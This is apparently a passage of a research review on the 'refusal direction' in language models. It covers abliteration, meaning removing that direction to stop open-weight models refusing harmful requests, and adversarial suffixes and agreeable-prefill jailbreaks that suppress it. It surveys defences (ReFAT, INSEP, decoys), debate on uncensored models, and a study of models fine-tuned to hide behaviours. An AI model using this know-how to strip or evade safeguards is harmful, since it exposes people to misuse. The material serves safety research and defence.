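Removing several of these directions together from Gemma 2 2B stopped more refusals than removing one. The gain probably didn't come just from removing more directions, because combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no improvement. But it took at least four independent directions to outperform the difference-in-means direction alone, so the original direction is probably still the most important one, even if it isn't the only one.

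An optimiser might also find vectors that affect refusal when a researcher edits activations along them but play no part in ordinary use. To check, the team searched for adversarial suffixes that suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found stopped refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. So text alone can change the model's activations along this direction. But the team selected the suffixes for that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction matters when a model refuses an ordinary harmful request.

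Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that optimising all their directions to produce the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They generated those responses by editing the models with the difference-in-means direction. A search with more varied targets could find more directions, so their count is a minimum.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

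A chat model may also decline a request because the request is incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 groups of requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six groups concern safety or content policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four are requests that treat the model as human, lack necessary information, have no knowable answer or need abilities the model doesn't have. The last group comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

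For each group, the team computed a direction as the difference in means between requests the model refused and ordinary requests it answered. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two groups' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same group had an average similarity above 0.95.

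The directions for plainly harmful requests were much closer to one another. Those for crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and a general set of safety concerns had similarities between 0.81 and 0.92. The direction from a broader safety dataset, which was the closest to Arditi's, had similarities of 0.65 to 0.73 with these four. A single direction therefore approximates refusal of harmful requests better than it approximates refusal in general.

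Joad's team tested whether this matters for behaviour by removing one direction derived from safety requests and counting how many requests of each kind the models still refused. The unedited Gemma had refused all 47 requests in each group.

| Group of requests | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Lacks necessary information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
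| Has no knowable answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| General safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Broad safety dataset | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| XSTest | 4% | 30% | 6% |

On Gemma, the edit stopped nearly all refusals about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics, but left more than a third of the refusals in each of the four groups unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues report that roughly 30% to 50% of refusals remained in those four groups. That range fits Gemma well, but the other two models varied more, from 11% to 49%. Llama also kept refusing 43% of the requests about general safety concerns, so its remaining refusals weren't limited to topics unrelated to safety.

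The Llama and Qwen figures need some caution because the team chose the requests based on Gemma's behaviour. We don't know how many of those requests Llama and Qwen refused before the edit, so we can't tell how many refusals the edit stopped.

The choice of examples also made a large difference. On Gemma, a direction computed from one selection of requests in the broad safety dataset stopped 96% of safety-related refusals, while a direction from another selection in the same dataset stopped only 2.5%. Removing most of the 11 groups' own directions stopped hardly any of Gemma's refusals, although adding them caused refusals. Some of the poor results may therefore come from how the team estimated the directions rather than how the model produces refusals.

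They report that a direction drawn from a mixture of all 11 groups worked much better, stopping 70% to 87% of refusals depending on the model. But their detailed results give those figures for other ways of choosing the examples. The directions drawn from an even mixture stopped 27% to 46% of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of examples. That weakens their evidence that removing one shared direction can stop every type of refusal.

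### One control, many styles

Adding the directions gave much more uniform results than removing them. At high strength, nearly all of the 11 directions made all three models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. This uniformity proves little by itself, because the results can't differ much once every refusal rate is close to 100%.

Weaker steering is a better test. In one such comparison on Llama, the unsteered model refused 44% of the requests it should refuse and 26% of harmless ones. Steering raised the first rate to between 46% and 60% and the second to between 30% and 34%, depending on the direction. The trade-off between the two rates was nearly the same whichever direction the team added.

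The results varied more on Gemma. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human and the one derived from XSTest both produced a 95% refusal rate on requests the model should refuse, but over-refusal was 38% with the first and 65% with the second. "Nearly the same" is therefore a fair summary of the Llama results but somewhat overstates the similarity on Gemma.

The directions also changed how the models refused. When the team added the direction from requests that treat the model as human, Gemma responded to a question about how to steal money from an old lady by saying that it was only an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction from incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand the question. A judge model classified Gemma's responses as the expected kind of refusal in 100% of cases with the first direction and 76% with the second. On Llama and Qwen, the first direction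 mostly produced ordinary objections about safety.

Adding either of two directions can have similar effects even when removing one doesn't fully remove the other. For example, suppose the first axis controls whether the model refuses, and the other two control the style. Let the safety direction be (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests be (1, 0, 1), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either raises the first entry by 1, so both make a refusal more likely by the same amount. But removing the safety direction from an activation of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still has half of the refusal signal.

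Joad and colleagues looked for such a common part among sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active on requests the model refused than on ordinary ones it answered. For each of 11 groups of requests, they kept the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer. In each of the three layers they checked, 878 to 893 features were on all 11 lists.

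They call this the shared core of refusal. A smaller number of features, such as one for harassment and one for requests to transcribe audio, appeared for only some groups and seem to account for differences in subject and style. When the team steered with an average of just ten top features from one group, the model refused more often, as it did with the original directions. Randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

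The overlap is large, but each list contains 1,000 features, and the team used only ten features for steering. Many of those further down the lists may barely distinguish refusals from other replies. The feature names may also be unreliable, because a language model assigned them. In one dataset, a feature's label was about messages that harm the public, while in another the same feature's label was about unsupported types of media.

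The directions may also be similar because the team calculated ten of the 11 by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If two groups of refused requests and the harmless pool were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless pool would have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even if the groups had nothing to do with refusal. The steering results are therefore better evidence for a shared core than the similarities are.

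### Refusal or perceived harm?

The two sets of requests used to compute the original direction differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, so the direction could represent either. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same calculation but calls the result a "harmfulness direction".

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the markup that follows it. Arditi's team had looked only at the markup. Llama 3 had refused 96% of harmful requests with the markup and 59% without it, which suggested that the markup matters for refusal.

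To separate harm from refusal, Zhao's team used harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by harm, so refused questions of this type resembled other harmless requests. At the end of the markup that follows the request, the activations grouped by refusal instead.

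The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the markup. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

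Both directions can cause refusals, so the team needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly".

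Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The team found similar results with other versions of the question and on the other models.

This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but it doesn't prove that the refusal direction contains nothing about harm. "No" is also a common way to start a refusal. Adding the refusal direction might make a request seem slightly more harmful, which favours "Certainly", while also making "No" more likely. If the push towards "No" were stronger, the answer wouldn't change, and the test would miss the smaller effect on perceived harm.

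Zhao and colleagues also help to explain an apparent conflict between earlier results. Arditi's team found that an adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction, while Zou's team found that requests remained recognisable as harmful when a suffix had worked. Zhao's team found that both can happen at once, because suffixes and some other jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the model's activations at the end of the request often still indicated harm. Persuasive rewording sometimes also made the request look harmless to the model.

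Other evidence from the same study favours a single refusal direction for the kind of harmful requests the original paper studied. The team computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of harm. On Qwen 2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness directions. Models seem to refuse different kinds of harm in much the same way, even though they represent the harms differently.

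Some of Joad's results on Gemma fit less well. The team computed two more directions from accepted to refused requests, one using only harmful requests and the other only harmless ones. If the usual direction represented only refusal, both should be very similar to it. In their largest dataset, the direction for harmful requests had a similarity of 0.47 with the usual one, and the direction for harmless requests had a similarity of just 0.10. The second result is less certain, because similarities were higher in some smaller datasets and this direction was less stable. Still, the usual direction in Gemma probably mixes refusal with something about the content of the request.

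Reblitz-Richardson examined how harm leads to refusal in OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions from throughout its training. The direction separating refused from accepted requests before chat and safety training had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the direction after it. That is about twice what matched random directions would give, so the earlier model contains at most a faint version of the later direction. Arditi's team found that their directions already separate harmful requests from harmless ones in base models. The two results are compatible because a direction can separate two groups even if the groups differ more along another direction.

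Reblitz-Richardson then copied parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying a wider set of moral features, whereas the model's moral judgements kept changing as more features were copied. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly simple signal of harm. Other models may differ, as refusal in Llama 3.1 responded to broader moral content.

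Models most likely have a harm signal that feeds into a separate refusal signal. The direction from Arditi's paper is closer to the refusal signal, because the team extracted it from the chat-template tokens, but the evidence doesn't show that it represents only one of the two. Zhao and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and warn that models may mix harm and refusal in ways they didn't find.

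### Do these results refute the paper?

The central experiment has held up. Later teams have also stopped models from refusing harmful requests by removing one direction, and no critic disputes that this works on the original models. Refusal is "mediated" by a single direction in the sense that changing that direction changes whether the model refuses.

The claim that only one direction can control refusal is wrong for the models Wollschläger's team tested. Limiting the claim to harmful requests doesn't make it true, because the team tested those too, including the same JailbreakBench collection. But the claim comes more from the original paper's title than from its experiments, which didn't test it. "A single direction can control refusal" would have been a safer title.

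Joad's team, by contrast, mostly shows that "refusal" in the original paper's title covers more than the paper tested. The team found that ablation leaves in place many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. This doesn't contradict the original study, which didn't test whether models decline those requests by the same mechanism. The shared core even suggests that the original team had found part of something more general.

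Refusal directions can also differ between languages. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that they are roughly parallel across languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found this only for Belarusian among the four languages it compared with English. The directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differed substantially from the English one, and the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English requests. Part of the difference comes from the choice of layer, since the refusal signal was strongest in later layers for Bashkir than for English. A model may therefore have a usable refusal direction for each language without having the same one for all of them.

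## What the refusal result meant for open-weight models

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can usually stop it from refusing by removing one direction, even though researchers still dispute the geometry of refusal. The practical questions are how well the edit works on later models, what else it changes, and whether developers can protect their models against it.

### A court that wanted fewer refusals

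Some people have legitimate reasons to remove refusal. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal cases describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings that nobody asked for.

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured over-alignment with 5,200 prompts in four languages, built from 100 passages in published rulings. They then applied an automated method derived from the original one to Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model than any in the refusal paper.

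| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the court's tasks | 6.8% | 0% |
| Adds a warning to the court's tasks | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Complies with harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| MMLU | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 92.0 | 92.5 |

This broadly repeats the original result. The model stopped refusing and kept nearly all its general ability, and its translations scored at most 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale. The edit also made the model far more likely to help with harmful requests, although the team only wanted it to translate and summarise rulings.

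Wuhrmann and colleagues also state that over-refusal on XSTest fell from 3.6% to zero. However, their table lists 0.0 in a column that otherwise shows changes, so it could instead mean that the rate stayed the same. The result on the court's own tasks doesn't have this ambiguity.

The size of the safety loss depends on the editing method. Another edited version of the same model, published by a third party, complied with 82.5% of the harmful requests.

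A gentler option, a one-sentence system prompt telling the model it was an assistant at the court, halved the refusal rate in a smaller test. The team still recommends ablation for criminal-law work. The tradeoff may be reasonable for a court, since only staff can use the edited model and the team hasn't released it, but it looks much worse for a model that anyone can download.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer model releases and found that safety training was not consistently harder to undo in the newer ones.

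### The cost in truthfulness

The 7.1-point drop on TruthfulQA is larger than any in the refusal paper's main comparison, where the biggest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. But it isn't unusual among later results. Wollschläger and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on seven models unedited, without the difference-in-means direction, and without the direction they had found by gradient descent.

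| Model | Unedited | Difference in means removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered every model's score by 3.0 to 8.3 points, with an average of 5.6. Gemma 2 9B lost the most, falling from 61.1 to 52.8, so the Swiss result is within this range, near the top. The effect is larger on many other models than the refusal paper's figures suggested.

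The last column helps to explain where the loss comes from. The optimised direction stopped refusals about as well, but removing it led to an average loss of only 3.1 points. So removing refusal doesn't account for all of the loss seen with the difference in means. The rest probably comes from other information that the difference in means picks up, since the optimisation penalised any change to the model's answers on harmless requests.

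Even the optimised direction lowered the score of all seven models. We can't tell from these results whether refusing and rejecting false claims share some mechanisms, or whether a still better direction would avoid the loss.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The first defence built on the refusal paper came out in September 2024, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* by Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta. They extended Arditi's experiment, which had used a single adversarial suffix, by testing four kinds of jailbreak on three models. They found that all four moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction.

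They also tested whether this shift made the jailbreaks work. They reran the successful jailbreak prompts but reset the models' activation along the direction to its usual level for harmful requests, and the jailbreaks mostly failed.

If many attacks work by suppressing one direction, a developer can imitate them cheaply during training. Ordinary adversarial training has to search for a new attack at every stage, which takes a lot of computation. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simply removes the direction instead:

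1. Take a harmful request and a suitable refusal.
2. With some probability *p*, remove the refusal direction while the model processes the request.
3. Adjust the weights to make the refusal more likely anyway.
4. Train on harmless requests with helpful answers as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
5. Recalculate the direction every few steps, because it moves as the weights change.

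In symbols, the training minimises

*loss = p × L(refusal, direction removed) + (1 − p) × L(refusal) + L(helpful answer)*

where *L* is large when the model considers the desired reply unlikely. When people use the finished model, nothing removes the direction.

A small example shows why this could work. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (8, 3) and harmless ones (0, 1), and the model's decision to refuse depends only on the first entry. Removing the first axis changes the averages to (0, 3) and (0, 1). Only the second entry now differs between the two kinds of request, and the training rewards the model for using it. An attacker who later removes the first axis leaves that second cue in place.

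The table shows how often each model produced harmful replies after Yu and colleagues removed its refusal direction. "Ordinary refusal training" means training on the same examples without removing the direction.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

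The improvement over ordinary refusal training was large, and the drawbacks were small. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.7 points. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, the three models lost between 0.07 and 0.26 points. Mistral also became somewhat more cautious, answering 88.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.4%. The training needed about half as many extra forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning uses.

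Some suffix attacks still got through. These tended to push Llama into another language or very colloquial English, while the team had computed the refusal direction from standard English instructions. The team suggests computing it from more varied instructions.

### Spreading, disguising or blurring the signal

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) made the refusal direction less useful to an attacker by changing how models refuse. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they fine-tuned three small models to explain fully why they were refusing, instead of giving a short stock apology. The longer refusal is meant to spread the signal over many tokens, leaving less of it in any single direction. After abliteration, the refusal rates of these models fell by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for the same models without the defence.

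In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (August 2026), Truong tried to disguise the refusal signal by editing the weights so that activations associated with refusal look random, then adjusting the parts of the model that use those activations so that they still respond as before. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. On Gemma 2 9B, the refusal score rose by 14.70 points, but the model lost more of its usefulness and produced harmful output about as often as before.

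*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), from the following month, describes a way to add a strong false signal to a finished model without fine-tuning it. The attacker's calculation then finds the decoy, and removing it leaves refusal intact. Young reports that this cut the success rate of one automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

A team at J.P. Morgan Chase took a different approach in November 2026. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that earlier defences such as ReFAT leave harmful and harmless requests far apart in the activations, so an attacker can always compute a new direction. INSEP therefore trains the model to bring the two groups together along the difference in means. It measures how far apart they are by

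*separability = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)*

where all four quantities refer to the amount along the direction. Suppose the averages are 8 and 0 and both variances are 4. The separability is 64/8 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3 and 2 and leaves the variances alone, it falls to 1/8. The two groups now overlap heavily, and an attacker who removes the direction removes very little that distinguishes them.

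Training could reach the same number by erasing the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but that would also destroy refusal. INSEP guards against this by also training the model to repeat its original refusals and helpful answers. To meet both goals, the model has to base its refusals on something other than the average difference between the two groups of requests.

### How well do the defences hold up?

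Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edit the weights. The fifth starts the model's reply with an agreeable phrase and makes the model continue from there.

They wanted to avoid rewarding a defence that makes a model useless, since a model that writes gibberish is also harmless. Their overall score is

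*score = (1 − harm) × worst of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU kept*

where harm is the average over the five attacks, and directness is the share of replies that actually answer the question. Each part runs from 0 to 1. A model with harm of 0.1, perfect MMLU retention and only half its replies coherent can score no more than 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45.

The table shows some of the results. ART is another method that trains a model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed. Representation rerouting, a broader safety method from 2024, disrupts the activations that produce harmful output.

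| Defence | Harm after direction removal, Qwen 2.5 7B | Coherence, Qwen 2.5 7B | Overall score, Qwen 2.5 7B | Average overall score, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | .052 | 1.000 | .864 | .799 |
| ART | .160 | .978 | .607 | .556 |
| None | .801 | .990 | .471 | .469 |
| Representation rerouting | .797 | .990 | .459 | .563 |
| Refusal aliases | .041 | .538 | .416 | .378 |
| ReFAT | .734 | .987 | .291 | .391 |

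INSEP had the highest overall score on all eight models. On Qwen, it left the MMLU score essentially unchanged and raised over-refusal from 5.1% to 6.4%. Its weakest result on Qwen was against an automated attack that searches for the best edit, where harm was .171, compared with .847 for the undefended model. Truong's refusal aliases allowed slightly less harm than INSEP after direction removal, but nearly half the model's replies were incoherent.

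Surprisingly, ReFAT scored below the undefended version on five of the eight models. On Qwen, it barely helped against direction removal and made the model more vulnerable to the other attacks that didn't use automated search. With the agreeable opening phrase, for example, ReFAT raised harm from .101 to .528.

This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Brugere's team ran each rival defence with its published settings, which its inventors had chosen for other models. The closest match between the two studies is Mistral 7B, although Brugere's team used a later version. On that model, ReFAT did raise the overall score, from .251 to .373. On Qwen, trying 100 settings per method improved most of the defences, by up to .32, but the best rival then scored .763, well below INSEP's score with default settings.

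There are also reasons to be cautious about INSEP's lead. Its inventors ran the comparison, and they trained it to resist agreeable opening phrases, which none of the rival defences were trained to do. The attacks also estimated their directions from prompts that overlapped heavily with INSEP's training prompts, although the team reports that the defence held when an attacker used entirely different ones. *Decoy Direction Optimization* appeared too late to include. The team did not try optimising a new direction against the defended model, the way Wollschläger's team did with ordinary models, and Brugere and colleagues describe INSEP as making attacks harder rather than impossible.

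The biggest gap is fine-tuning, which they leave out as a separate threat. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples instead of removing a direction, so a defence that stops only ablation leaves another easy route open. Defences against fine-tuning can also leave a model open to ablation. Young cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B in which 79–98% of attacks succeeded despite such defences when the attacker could try many versions of ablation, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

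These methods also cannot protect a model that is already public. A developer can build a defence into the next release, but people who downloaded the previous one will still have their copies.

### Did publishing the method do harm?

Nanda later wrote that the refusal paper's team had discussed this question before publishing. He thought publication was clearly fine. It was already well known that anyone could cheaply fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, so he expected people who wanted an uncensored model to do that. He added that one motivated person is enough to uncensor an open model, because everyone else can use the result.

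This argument is in tension with the abstract of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which describes the edit as "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning". If that is true, the paper made safeguards easier to remove, even if it didn't make anything new possible.

Nanda later agreed that he had misjudged the demand. He counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. He attributed this to the method being easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and to the good software and tutorials other people had written for it. But he still believes that uncensored open models would have been available without the paper, and that its effect on research outweighs its effect on misuse.

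Independent counts give some support to both views. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced links between models and training datasets on Hugging Face and identified 11,598 uncensored models. They tested a sample of 84, and all were uncensored. They could also tell how developers had made most of the 11,598.

| How developers made the model | Number of models |
|---|---|
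| Compressing an existing uncensored model | 8,647 |
| Training or fine-tuning on unfiltered or harmful data | 1,620 |
| Merging an uncensored model with others | 744 |
| Abliteration | 548 |

Compression only makes a model smaller so that it can run on cheaper computers. Among the models that were neither compressed nor merged, fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one. Lin and colleagues also found that the growth in uncensored models began in April 2023, a year before the refusal post. Both findings support Nanda's claim that such models would have existed anyway.

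However, the comparison somewhat understates recent demand for abliteration, since fine-tuning had a head start of at least a year. The total also includes popular models that never had safeguards to remove. The 548 doesn't include compressed copies of abliterated models, which probably explains much of the gap between it and Nanda's 5,000.

Abliteration didn't produce more dangerous models than fine-tuning did. In a small sample, the abliterated models answered 68% of harmful prompts, up from 12.5% for the models they came from. The fine-tuned models answered 78%, up from 21%.

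Developers published uncensored models faster once removing refusal became easier. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and includes 3,471 original uncensored models, or 12,360 entries with copies, merges and datasets. Until November 2025, developers published about 89 originals a month. Then somebody released a program that automates abliteration, and the average rose to about 338 a month. Developers used the program to make 132 new models in its first month and 54% of new originals in early 2026. The number of people and groups producing such models also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

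Output nearly quadrupled when ablation became easy, even though fine-tuning had been available throughout. This is the best evidence that the paper made a difference. Ease of use clearly mattered, although some of the increase must have other causes, since close to half of the new models didn't come from the program.

Having more uncensored models doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though, because someone who wants one needs only one good one. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on uncensored models began to rise in mid-2025, months before the program came out. It attributes this to better ways of installing and running models rather than to the number of models available.

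Those applications are the closest thing in these studies to evidence of actual harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or malware. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model did the classifying, and nobody checked it against human judgements, so the 25% is a rough estimate. It also covers every kind of uncensored model, not just abliterated ones.

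Lin and colleagues are more worried than Nanda and call the scale of uncensored models alarming. They found these models in 52 commercial or public web applications and in 32 listings on underground forums, where experienced users were helping newcomers. They consider the low cost of making such models central to the danger, and they want hosting sites to search for them instead of waiting for complaints.

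Removing a model from a site does little once others have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, often in other people's accounts. This supports Nanda's point that one motivated person is enough. It also makes a mistaken decision to publish hard to correct, because neither the authors nor the hosting sites can take back the method or the models.

I think Nanda is right that uncensored models would have existed without the paper, but the researchers were too optimistic in expecting it to add no risk. The paper made an existing kind of misuse cheaper, and many more people took it up than they had expected. We can't tell from these studies how much harm resulted, because none compares what people did with abliterated models to what they would have done with fine-tuned ones.

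Given Zou's earlier demonstration, withholding the refusal paper would probably only have delayed the method. A delay would have been most useful if developers had used it to prepare defences, but they would have needed to know about the weakness first. ReFAT, a defence based on the refusal paper's central idea, appeared three months after that paper.

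## Have safety researchers and AI developers used the methods?

Many researchers have cited the three MATS papers and used their methods in their own experiments. Anthropic uses steering in its pre-release safety tests, but there is little sign that developers steer the models they sell.

Nanda later said the refusal paper had more than 400 citations. This shows that people noticed the paper, but many cite a paper only for a general idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, cites the refusal paper among others for the view that behaviours are roughly linear directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that safety researchers shouldn't depend on that hypothesis, but recommends the ActAdd paper as a good citation for it.

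### Refusing only some requests

A developer can't use a refusal vector as a safeguard if it makes the model refuse harmless requests too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called CAST, which adds the refusal vector only when a request resembles a chosen category, such as hate speech. All the authors except Lee were at IBM Research.

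CAST needs two vectors. The behaviour vector *v* makes the model refuse, and the condition vector *c* represents the category. At a chosen layer, the program takes the activation *h*, finds the part of it that lies along *c* (its projection), and computes the cosine similarity between the two. The edit is

*steered activation = h + f × α × v*

where α is the strength, and *f* is 1 if the similarity is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

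Suppose *c* is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and its projection onto *c* is (3, 0), so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6 and CAST adds the refusal vector. The activation (5, 12) has length 13, so its similarity is 5/13 = 0.38 and CAST does nothing. The activation (−3, 4) also has a similarity of 0.6, because the measure is the same whether an activation points along *c* or in the opposite direction.

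In some layers, requests in the category have a lower similarity than other requests, so the rule has to be reversed. Lee's team therefore used an automated search to choose the best layer and threshold, and whether the model should refuse above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the best rule was to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

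The team built the behaviour vector from 10,000 contrast pairs, made by combining 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a helpful reply. They built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories, each paired with a random harmless one. They then tested CAST on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, with CAST | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, with CAST |
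|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering. On this test, CAST gave Hermes about the same protection as ordinary safety training. The comparison is rough because Meta may have trained its model with a different definition of harmful. With CAST, Hermes still answered about one harmful request in six.

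Users can combine conditions, for example to refuse requests about either hate speech or legal opinions. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This worked even on types of requests the team hadn't used to build the vector, but less well when the permitted category resembled the others. When the team removed some of a model's existing refusals and added new ones at the same time, the new ones were generally less effective.

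CAST draws on both the MATS papers and parallel work. Lee and colleagues take the basic formula from ActAdd, cite CAA on the choice of strength, and cite the refusal paper for the problem they address. But they compute their vectors with PCA instead of a difference in means, following Zou's team and others.

Several later methods also steer selectively, including three listed in *ALTSTEER*. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and SafeSwitch uses a probe to decide when to intervene. AlphaSteer learns an edit that has almost no effect on harmless requests. For example, if harmless activations all lay along the first axis, an edit that depended only on the second coordinate would not change them. *ALTSTEER* adds a second kind of steering, which moves the reply from a refusal towards a constructive alternative.

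### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the difference in means to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure needs only the user's description of a trait in ordinary language to produce the vector. CAA, by contrast, needs a dataset of questions about each behaviour.

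Developers can use a persona vector to monitor a model as well as to steer it. Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's character. Suppose a model's activations average 1 along the sycophancy vector before fine-tuning and 4 afterwards. The increase would be a sign that the model may have become more sycophantic, and the developer might reverse the change by subtracting 3 along that vector from the activations whenever the model runs.

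Chen and colleagues also added the vector during training. Training on data that contains a lot of flattery normally changes the weights until the model flatters. Adding the vector already makes the model more inclined to flatter, so training changes the weights less. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should be less sycophantic than if it had been trained without it.

Andy Arditi, the first author of the refusal paper, also co-wrote the persona-vectors paper, so at least one researcher carried the approach from MATS into work at Anthropic. According to the same textbook, another team has since extended the approach by making ten vectors for the Big Five personality traits, two for each, and found that adding vectors together combined their effects.

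### Finding hidden behaviours

Researchers have also tested whether steering can make a model reveal something it was trained to hide. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it when asked. Another AI system then investigated each model with a set of tools, including one that samples the model's replies while steering it.

To make an honesty vector, the team took activations on responses to prompts that asked for honesty and subtracted activations on responses to prompts that asked for deception. They added the vector at every token and chose the strength that produced the most confessions on a separate set of examples. They also tried persona vectors, which worked less well.

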